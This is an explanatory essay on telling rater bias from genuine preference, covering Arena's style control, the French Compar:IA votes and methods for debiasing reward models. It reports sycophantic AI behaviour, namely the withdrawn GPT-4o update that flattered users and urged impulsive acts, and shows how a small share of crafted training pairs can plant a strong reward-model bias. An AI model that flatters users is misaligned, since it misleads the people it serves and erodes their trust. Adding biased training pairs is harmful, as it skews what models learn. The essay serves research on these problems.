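The secret correction leaves careful readers 0.3 too low, because they subtract the bias a second time, but it removes an error of 0.3 for everyone else. It therefore reduces the average error if fewer than half of readers discount the bias, and the evidence suggests that few could discount it by the right amount. So the case against it can't rest on accuracy alone. Honesty is a stronger ground, because a site that presents 4.1 as the average its customers gave is making a false statement, even if 4.1 is a good estimate of quality.

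Neither consideration counts against an open correction. A site could show the customers' average of 4.4 next to an adjusted estimate of 4.1 and explain the difference. The adjusted Yelp average would also be acceptable if the site labeled it as an estimate. But readers would have to notice the label, and a one-paragraph summary leaves little room for an explanation.

If hiding a correction misleads readers, many uncorrected summaries mislead them too, because the aggregator doesn't disclose how it chose which reviews to include. A shopper who reads that customers like the blender's power but find it loud doesn't know that the aggregator ignored both 1-star reviews because they shared no keyword with the others.

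If customers praise a blender for the same few qualities but complain about many different faults, a rule that keeps only common themes will remove more criticism than praise from every summary. A defender of uncorrected summaries could reply that readers expect a summary to leave things out, but don't expect anyone to adjust the balance of opinion. That is a fair defense of omissions that favor neither side, but it works less well when the omissions all lean in one direction, as in the blender example.

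If complaints make up 40% of the statements in the reviews but only 15% of those in the summaries, the summaries underreport complaints. Developers can measure and correct this error by comparing the summaries with the reviews, without testing the products or deciding whether the reviewers were right.

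## Telling a bias from a preference in votes on AI answers

Correcting the evaluations themselves takes a longer argument than correcting a summary that misreports them:

1. The evaluations depart from the target.
2. The departure is an error and not a preference.
3. Developers can estimate its size.
4. Subtracting the estimate brings the result closer to the target.

All of this holds for order effects in votes. The halo effect is usually hard to correct because its size can't be worked out from old scores. When voters favor answers for their length and look, it is hard to say whether they are making an error at all. If visitors to a website tend to vote for long answers with headings and bold text, they may be falling for appearances, or they may find such answers more useful.

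Style control estimates how answers would rank if they had the same length and formatting. It is a good test of the argument because several sites use it and publish the results.

### How Arena adjusts for style

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. In 2024 the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high there, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, examined whether the way answers were presented could explain these rankings. It measured each answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted its headers, bold passages and lists.

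For each feature, they calculated a relative difference between the two answers:

(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount).

An answer of 520 tokens is barely longer than one of 500, and the formula gives 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and the formula gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. Li and colleagues then rescaled these differences so that features with different spreads were comparable, and added them to the Bradley-Terry model:

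P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A's score − B's score + weight × style difference))).

Each of the four features has one such weight, and a computer estimates the weights and the models' scores together. This is possible because the same two models meet on many questions, and the relative length of their answers varies from one question to the next. If models do better than usual on the questions where they write more than usual, length gets a positive weight.

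The original post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), gives length a weight of 0.249. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would therefore win about 56% of the votes. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When the researchers left length out, the weights for lists and bold text rose to 0.111 and 0.056. Long answers tend to contain more of both, so these weights then reflected part of the association between length and votes.

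The ranking changed noticeably. The table shows five models' places, including ties:

| Model | No adjustment | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On hard prompts, some models moved further. Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first on both lists. How far a model moves depends on both the weights and how unusual its answers are, so formatting could move Claude 3 Opus further than length did.

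According to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the adjusted ranking has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. The weights seem to have been fairly steady around that time, since LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found little change in them.

Arena does not apply the same adjustment to every leaderboard. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the leaderboard for AI search went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025. The staff had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently than votes on ordinary chat, and they wanted to study the difference first. A search answer may be long because it quotes and cites its sources, so an adjustment that suits ordinary chat could wrongly penalize its length.

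In May 2026 Arena added terms for two more influences it had found in votes collected in the middle of ordinary chats. The answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers. A user may have a good reason to want a conversation to continue in the same manner. But the second advantage depends on which model happened to come before, so it is poor evidence of which model is better in general.

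### One weight, two explanations

Li and colleagues describe length and formatting as confounders, influences on the votes that can be mistaken for a model's strength. But they concede that "the definition of a confounder is to some extent up to our interpretation". They say the formula could also include words associated with refusing a request, although a refusal is not really a matter of style. The formula can be used to estimate a weight for any feature, whether or not that feature is part of what makes an answer good.

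They also acknowledge that longer answers may be better answers. A step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem, for instance, adds both length and quality.

Let s be the influence of length itself on the vote, and q the amount by which real quality tends to rise with length, both per standard deviation. We can estimate only their sum, s + q, from the votes, which is another identifiability problem. A weight of 0.249 could be all bias, all quality or any mixture of the two, and more votes of the same kind would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

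Suppose one model's answers are on average one standard deviation longer than its rival's, and voters judge quality correctly apart from the bias. Without style control, the model's lead is too large by s. Style control subtracts s + q, which makes the lead too small by q. Style control therefore brings the ranking closer to real quality only if s is greater than q, that is, if bias makes up more than half of the weight. If s is 0.15 and q is 0.10, the error shrinks from 0.15 to 0.10. If the values are swapped, it grows from 0.10 to 0.15.

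The balance between bias and preference probably differs between tasks. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) applied style control to votes on answers about images. The weight of length was 0.46 for describing a picture, 0.36 for creative writing, 0.20 for coding and 0.19 for homework. Voters rejected both answers in 11% of votes on picture descriptions, against 31% for homework. The researchers suspect that when both descriptions are good enough, people choose by style. If so, much of the weight for this task reflects something other than correctness. But a reader who asks for a description may want a fuller one, and the researchers say that writing to suit such preferences is not necessarily bad.

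Style control can nearly erase one model's lead over another. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then let people compare the results with NVIDIA's own trained version. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. NVIDIA's version led the best of the agents' models by 1,182 points to 1,161 without style control, but the two were nearly level with it, at 1,095 and 1,094.

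In a second round, the agents received the votes on their models and trained the models further. One model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-adjusted gap to NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35. Sixty-one tokens is about 45 words, which is too short for many questions, so much of the added length was probably useful. The style weights also changed between rounds. The weight for bold text fell from 0.223 to −0.007, with each estimate based on roughly a thousand votes. An arena with so few votes cannot reliably measure separate style effects, whether or not those effects are biases.

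### What 137,293 French votes show

The most detailed study of style in an AI arena is by Zilinskas and colleagues. They used votes from Compar:IA, the French government's site, to rank the 116 models with at least 100 votes. They reconstructed what each voter had seen when voting, leaving out anything the models wrote afterwards. Besides formatting and length, they measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. Their main measure of vocabulary is the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words, averaged over the answer. Unlike a simple count of different words, this measure hardly depends on the answer's length.

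The table gives the change in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation difference. All the estimates control for which models wrote the answers. Those in the last column come from the 127,092 votes with complete measurements.

| Feature | By itself | With the other formatting features | With all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
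| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

In an otherwise even contest, odds that are 11% higher raise the chance of winning from 50% to only 52.6%, and odds that are 16.8% higher raise it to 53.9%. The estimates can't be compared directly with Arena's weights because Zilinskas and colleagues used absolute rather than relative differences between answers.

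The estimates for formatting shrink from left to right because formatting elements tend to occur together and in long answers. The estimate for lists ends up indistinguishable from zero. Only the estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety remained fairly stable across versions of the analysis. Vocabulary variety also looks the least like mere presentation. An answer full of specific technical terms would score high on it, so adjusting for it may remove some of the effect of content. When Zilinskas and colleagues excluded capitalized words as a rough way of removing names, the estimate for vocabulary variety was still +13.3%.

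Small differences in odds produced large movements in the ranking. With all features included, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3, whose answers are more concise, rose 43. In July 2026, style control, which the site's live leaderboard applies by default, moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

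Many people expect GPT-5.3 to be strong, partly because of other rankings, and so would find the adjusted order more believable. For evidence independent of that expectation, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that do not use votes. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covers 38 of the models. Its correlation was 0.72 with the unadjusted ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 with the ranking adjusted for everything. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six.

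None of the changes from the formatting adjustment was large enough to rule out chance, so the benchmarks don't show that style control made the ranking worse, but they also give no evidence that it made the ranking track capability better. The comparison is a limited test of quality because GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were missing from the broadest benchmark, and arena visitors may want things from an answer that no benchmark measures.

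The votes alone are also not enough to separate bias from quality. Models that use more formatting have higher unadjusted ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could mean that voters give formatting too much weight, or that the companies with the best models also teach them to organize their answers well. Adding a score for each model accounts for its average strength, but not for cases where it writes an unusually good answer and also formats it more. The dataset doesn't include voters' reasons either.

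Zilinskas and colleagues therefore advise arenas to publish the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side and to explain what the adjustment removes. Readers can then see how much a model's rank depends on presentation without accepting either ranking as correct. Arena has released the history of its text, vision, search and document leaderboards in both forms. Publishing both rankings answers most of the objection to hidden corrections, though many readers will look only at the default.

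### The experiment that could separate them

A site can measure the influence of formatting by changing it at random while keeping the words the same. In a random half of its comparisons, it could remove only the bold formatting from one answer. The wording would be equally good on average in both halves, so a difference in that answer's share of the votes would have to come from the bold formatting. In the notation above, this measures s separately from q.

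A large arena collects enough votes to run such a test. If bold text raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, about 11,500 votes, less than a tenth of the number in the French data, would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. In 2024, Li and colleagues planned randomized trials of length and markdown. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

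In the French data, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely on formatting until they have seen how well the models follow instructions and respond to corrections. But voters choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways. If the first explanation is right, randomly adding or removing bold text should change more votes after one question than after several.

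Length is harder to randomize because adding 200 words to an answer nearly always changes its content. An experimenter can add or remove repetition, but that measures how padding influences votes, not the value of an extra example.

Whether an influence on a vote is an error depends on what the voter was trying to do, so even a perfect experiment would leave part of the dispute open. If bold text wins votes when the words stay the same, it might be misleading readers or helping them find what they need. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals improved learning on average.

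### Whether voters have a true preference

Philosophers and economists faced this problem long before AI, when they asked which preferences a collective decision should count. The political theorist Robert Goodin (1986), in *Laundering Preferences*, distinguishes two kinds of filter. An output filter counts every preference but blocks some results, as a bill of rights does. An input filter leaves certain preferences out of the count, which Goodin calls laundering. He argues that laundering can respect people instead of overruling them, because people have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't.

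Style control is an input filter, since it removes part of what the votes express before the ranking appears. Goodin's argument supports it if voters would rather not have formatting influence them, but not if they like formatting and are content with that.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to do without hidden preferences. They describe every choice by the available options and by its ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation, such as the order of the options, that may affect the choice but not how good the result is. In their framework, A is better than B for a person only if she never chooses B when A is available, whatever the conditions. If her choice between A and B changes with the conditions, the framework leaves them unranked.

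Analysts may then set some choices aside, but only with evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain, who look left before stepping into the road and don't see the traffic coming from the right. They step out because they think the road is clear, so their choice isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit.

Suppose a voter chooses answer A when only A has bold text, and answer B when only B has it. If bold text is an ancillary condition, her choices conflict and the two answers are unranked. If it is part of the answer, she had different options each time, and choosing the formatted one is consistent. Someone applying the framework has to decide which description is right, the same decision that Li and colleagues left to interpretation. Arena votes also rarely reveal the conflict, because a visitor normally votes on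 a pair of answers only once.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) raise a deeper objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They argue that much of behavioral economics treats a person as a perfectly rational chooser inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that removing the shell's errors would reveal the chooser's true preferences. They see no reason to believe that this inner chooser exists.

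They discuss a man whose choice between cake and fruit depends on which one a cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine him with unlimited attention, memory and reasoning ability. He might still want the cake more when it is at the front, because a desire that varies with the display need not involve a mistake in reasoning.

This objection applies more strongly to formatting than to order. An aggregator can average votes over both orders of two answers, but every answer has a format, even if it is plain text, which some people dislike. There may be no fact about which answer a voter would prefer if neither had any appearance. If so, a ranking adjusted for formatting would be a calculation about equally formatted answers and wouldn't show what voters really thought.

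The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct for people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. They can ask what someone would prefer without a particular error, and treat the answer as evidence of what is good for her. This seems right for definite mistakes. If a voter picks an answer because she thinks an invented quotation in it is real, we can say she would change her vote if she learned the truth, without knowing her other preferences.

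Bernheim's distinction between direct and indirect judgments, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), helps tell a bias from a preference. Direct judgments are about things people care about for their own sake, and indirect judgments are about which option will get them those things. "I enjoy reading this" is a direct judgment, so an analyst has no standard for overruling it. An indirect judgment, such as "This answer is longer, so it is probably more accurate," can be false.

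On this view, Infante and colleagues are right that people who like formatting need not have some purer preference underneath, but their objection still leaves room for correcting votes that rest on a false belief about an answer. Those votes are hard for an arena to identify because it records only which answer a voter preferred, and that preference can reflect a false belief, a taste for formatting, or both.

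### Shortcuts that usually work

Even a judgment based on appearances may be sensible. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer criticizes researchers for finding biases where people make no demonstrable mistake. He argues that we should judge a rule of thumb by how well it works in the setting where people use it.

In his best-known example, described in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), he and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the American students got it right, compared with all of the German students. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and picked it for that reason. The shortcut works because people tend to hear more about large cities. Its validity is the fraction of pairs for which it gives the right answer, out of all the pairs where someone can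 use it.

Length may be a similar cue. If the longer of two answers is better in 60% of cases, a voter who can't judge the content will be right more often by choosing the longer one than by tossing a coin.

Voters may also be biased by waiting time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena in which both answers appear on the screen as the models produce them. People preferred answers that took longer to load, even after Scale AI accounted for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but warns that an unmeasured factor could explain the result. They may be partly right to make that association, since the Claude models that reasoned before answering did better than other Claude models on difficult questions, though they had little advantage on easier ones. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time,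 the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from joint second to seventh. The adjustment may have removed a bias toward slower answers, some of the real benefit of reasoning, or both.

A good shortcut for one voter can still distort a ranking. Suppose one model always writes longer answers than its rival, and its answers are better in 60% of cases. If everyone votes by length, each voter is right 60% of the time, but the model wins every vote. An aggregator can measure length without voters, but it needs them to judge the qualities it can't measure.

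Gigerenzer's point is a reason not to call these voters irrational, or to treat the whole effect of length as error, since length carries some information about quality. It still leaves room for some correction of their votes. An ideal correction would keep only the part of longer answers' advantage that reflects better quality, and measuring that part requires checking which answers were actually better. The check also has to be recent, because length stops being a useful sign of quality once developers train models to write longer answers.

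### Three tests for calling an influence a bias

These arguments suggest three tests for whether an influence on votes is a bias. Would voters reject the influence if they saw how it affected their votes? Does it change their votes when nothing relevant has changed? Do the votes it affects turn out to be wrong when checked against an outside standard?

The right test for bias depends on what a ranking is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure what people want from an answer, the most important test is whether voters would reject a feature's influence on their votes, whereas for accuracy or usefulness it is how the votes compare with an outside standard. Changing one feature of an answer at a time shows how much that feature influences votes, but someone still has to decide whether it is irrelevant.

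People who voted for a longer answer would probably disown the vote if the extra length was padding, but not if it was a helpful example. A site could test this by highlighting the repetition in a long answer and letting people vote again. Asking them whether length had swayed them would be less reliable, since the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment did not notice what had changed their ratings.

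Lengthening an answer with repetition is an irrelevant change, but lengthening it with information is not. The French votes suggest that voters may be responding to both. Among answers shorter than the median, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Short answers often leaving out something useful would explain this difference, but a bias that weakens as answers get longer would produce much the same pattern.

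Chou and colleagues had doctoral students judge answers about images, which provides an outside standard for the votes. Excluding ties, the students agreed with ordinary voters 72% of the time and with one another 77% of the time. These similar rates are reassuring about the votes in general, but experts may also like long answers. Checking facts and omissions separately would be a better test. On present evidence, a developer has good reason to remove the effect of padding but not the whole effect of length.

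The closest evidence on politeness concerns friendly and enthusiastic tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used an AI model to classify the tone of answers on Arena. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. They think the very negative answers' wins reflect users who asked a chatbot to insult them for fun. After they accounted for the models, length and formatting, the weight for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length.

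A student who wants encouragement before an exam has no reason to disown her preference for a warm answer, but someone checking the dose of a medicine would probably be unhappy to learn that a friendly tone had led her to choose the wrong number. A researcher could test the effect of tone by writing the same facts in a warm and a neutral version and showing each to a random half of voters. The difference in tone is irrelevant to the medicine question, but warmth is part of what the student asked for.

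The outside standard is easiest to apply to facts. Hosking and colleagues' raters missed more errors in assertive answers, and the same method could be used to test whether raters also miss more in friendly ones. If they did, friendliness would bias ratings of accuracy, but it could still be a legitimate reason to prefer an answer overall. Subtracting the effect of tone from every vote could therefore remove a legitimate preference along with the bias.

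Most readers would stand by their preference for an answer that bolds its main point, though they might not if they learned that the bold words were chosen at random. Bold text also suits the randomized test best, because a site can remove the bolding without changing the words.

The existing votes give some hints about how people use bold text. In the French data, bold text went with 38.9% higher odds of an answer being preferred when people asked for advice, and 34.7% higher odds when they asked for a summary. For translations, where emphasis has no obvious purpose, the estimate was −11.8% and indistinguishable from zero. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the questions with a rough keyword method, so these figures are only suggestive. Still, the pattern fits people using bold text to find their way around an answer, because a blind attraction to it should have appeared in translations too.

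To judge bold text by something other than votes, researchers could measure whether it helps people find and remember the important information more accurately. The studies of learning suggest that well-placed bold text would help. Bold text on the wrong words might win just as many votes without helping, and a style control that only counts bold passages would subtract the same amount in both cases.

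## Correcting preference labels before training on them

A ranking with the wrong style adjustment misleads people about which AI model is better, but it leaves the models' answers unchanged. Errors in a reward model do more damage, because developers train a chatbot to produce the answers that the reward model scores highest. If the preference labels slightly favor flattery, the chatbot may end up flattering nearly everyone.

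### How training enlarges a small tilt

How much training enlarges a tilt depends on the penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behavior. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, give the formula for the best trade-off between score and penalty. For two possible answers to the same question, it implies that

new odds = old odds × e^(score lead / strength of the penalty).

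Suppose annotators choose the more flattering of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the flattering answer a reward 0.20 higher than the other's. If the chatbot gave the two answers equally often before training, and the penalty for departing from its earlier behavior has a strength of 1, it will give the flattering one 55% of the time after training, the same proportion as in the votes. That share rises to 88% with a strength of 0.1 and to 98% with 0.05.

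Real training usually stops before it reaches this ideal end point. The formula also amplifies sincere preferences as much as errors, so amplification alone isn't evidence of bias. But even if developers leave every label unchanged, a model trained with a weak penalty won't faithfully represent the proportions in which annotators expressed their preferences.

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), some kinds become stronger after training on preferences, and it is often unclear whether the reward model, the training algorithm or their combination is responsible.

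### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

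That assessment was early and doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and went with the users' response. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't reveal that the model has learned to please them too much. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement on the episode, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

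Later experiments suggest why such feedback misleads. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others. Yet users considered the sycophantic AI higher in quality and more trustworthy, according to a summary of the work. A thumbs-up from such a user accurately records satisfaction but is poor evidence that the advice was good.

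### Bias in the labels and bias that the model adds

A reward model may favor flattery because the annotators did, or for some other reason. To find out which, a researcher has to compare the reward model's choices with people's choices on the same answers.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, such as praise for the user's insightful question, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions had gone through an AI rewrite, side effects of rewriting were less likely to explain a preference between them. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority judgment served as the standard.

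The preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from chance. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed more than half the time. Some disagreement is inevitable because a majority of three people is a noisy measure of opinion.

The labels explain part of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind their four reward models. When only one answer contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. But on the rewritten pairs, where the rest of the answer stayed much the same, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Perhaps the annotators had chosen answers with jargon because knowledgeable answers tend to contain it, and the model learned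 to reward the jargon itself.

Flattery followed a different pattern. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it no more often. The AI judges in the study, which were general-purpose language models asked to pick the better answer, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human annotators with AI judges like these could add a bias towards flattery that the annotators didn't have.

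These annotators seem less fond of flattery than the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the annotators were reading praise for somebody else's opinion, while Cheng's participants were discussing their own conflicts. If so, thumbs-up ratings from users need more correction for flattery than labels from paid annotators do.

A reward model can also learn a strong bias from a small share of its labels. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added pairs of answers to a training set of about 71,600 pairs. The two answers in each added pair were identical except that one was in bold or formatted as a list, and the label always favored the formatted version. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%. The resulting reward model preferred bold text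 in 89.0% of tests and lists in 92.5%, compared with 49.0% and 52.5% without the added pairs.

In most pairs the two answers differ in content, so a model can learn little from them about the value of bold text on its own. The added pairs differ only in bold text, and their labels all agree. Developers therefore can't judge the danger of a bias by counting how many labels it affects.

The same researchers report a bias toward longer answers that apparently didn't come from the labels. In another dataset, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the question), yet the reward model's scores on a separate benchmark had a correlation of 0.53 with length. This evidence is weaker because the longer answers in that benchmark may have been better.

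### Teaching the model to reject a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the answer that people had rejected. The other answer remained the winner, so with enough of these pairs, a model is repeatedly trained on examples in which the losing answer has the feature.

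The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had scored lists about as favorably as people did, and sycophancy less favorably, so there was no excess to remove. The correction only added error, as subtracting a fixed amount from a star rating does when the rating isn't biased.

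In this method, developers decide in advance that a feature is bad and train the model to avoid it. If they had first compared the model with people on each feature, they would have found that two of the five corrections were unnecessary.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

If the annotators themselves make the error, a comparison with their majority can't reveal it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore reduce the influence of individual labels that look biased. They do so through the rationality parameter, β, which describes how reliably a person chooses the answer she values more:

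P(A beats B) = logistic(β × (A's score − B's score)),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). With β at 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and an answer with a lead of 2 points wins 88% of the time. With β at 0.5 it wins 73% of the time, and with β at 0 the choice is a coin toss.

Developers normally use one β for all labels, which treats every mistake as noise. Horter and colleagues calculate a separate one for each label:

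β = logistic(k × (θ − D)).

D is an AI detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k determines how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, which gives these weights:

| Detector's estimate, D | β |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.953 |
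| 0.4 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

The estimate depends on the answer a person chose as well as the question. In a famous puzzle, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A label that favors the second answer should get a high D and lose most of its weight, while a label that favors the first keeps its weight. When Horter and colleagues let β depend only on whether the question tended to elicit a bias, the correction brought no improvement.

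Suppose three of four annotators choose the wrong answer, and the detector gives their labels a D of 0.5 and the fourth person's label a D of 0.3. Without a correction, the wrong answer leads by 1.1. With the weights in the table and k at 30, the 0.2 difference in D is enough for one label to outweigh three, and the right answer leads by about 2.6. If the two estimates were reversed, the wrong answer's lead would grow to 4.9.

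Lowering β for every label by the same factor would not help, because it scales up all the scores equally and the majority's answer still scores highest.

### What the test of this method measured

Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions, one with 205 questions and the other with about 29,000. Each question had a correct answer and an answer typical of some bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Nobody labeled the answers. The researchers simulated annotators by creating three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer to each question. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a small language model, which answered new questions:

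| Language model | Correct, larger set | Correct, smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| After training with the same β for all labels | about 1.7% | 9% to 10% |
| After training with a separate β for each label | 67.6% | 49.2% |

In the middle row, three quarters of the labels were wrong, and the models trained on them amplified the error, giving the wrong answer nearly every time. The correction prevented this in both sets. However, each question had only two options, so 49.2% is about what guessing would achieve, and the smaller test had only 21 questions. The result on the larger set is much more convincing, although accuracy there still fell to 53.5% when biased labels outnumbered correct ones by five to one.

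It is less clear that the method recovered anything from the simulated people's labels. The detector for the smaller set, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the more biased answer in 98.0% of pairs. When one answer is correct and the other biased, this amounts to finding the correct answer, so the developers could have let the detector label the data and ignored the simulated people. The detector for the larger set, a small Mistral model, was right in 82.2% of pairs, and the benefit of the correction depended heavily on its accuracy. The correction raised the share of right answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%.

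The researchers also used known answers to set up the detector. They chose k and θ by checking which values best separated correct from biased choices. For the larger set, they used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the detector was usually wrong, and reversed its scores for those. A developer who wants to correct for flattery has no known answers for either step. Without them, the detector is another judge with its own biases, and the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored flattery more than people did.

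Horter and colleagues recognize that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism. They reply that they allow this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That is a good defense for the Linda puzzle, where the mistake is logical, but it doesn't cover an annotator who prefers a warm reply to a cold one.

### What other methods assume

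Several other methods leave the labels alone and change the reward model. Li, Cheng and colleagues add a second, smaller network during training that predicts an unwanted feature, such as which of two answers is longer, from the reward model's internal signals. Training penalizes the reward model more when these predictions are more accurate. The method keeps the information that predicts people's choices and minimizes the information about the unwanted feature. It can remove complicated relationships that a simple correlation would miss.

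With this method, the preference for bold text fell from 89.0% to 51.2% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 52.0%. The correlation with length fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. The developers have to name the unwanted feature beforehand and be able to measure it. They also have to assume that it carries no useful information, a problem style control also has with length.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes a way to correct a reward model without retraining it. The method finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with a feature such as length or the number of exclamation marks, and sets them to their typical values whenever the model scores an answer. Fewer than 2% of the model's neurons are changed. In one example, a reward model had narrowly preferred a long, well-formatted answer that attributed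 autumn colors to an invented hormone. After the intervention, it preferred the short, correct answer.

This approach assumes that the selected neurons do little else. Its results were mixed. On a benchmark where the better answer is the plainer one, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for another. A simpler method that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it raised the second model's accuracy on these pairs to 80.1%. But it cut accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs where the better answer was the more stylish one, which suggests it had largely replaced a bias for style with a bias against it.

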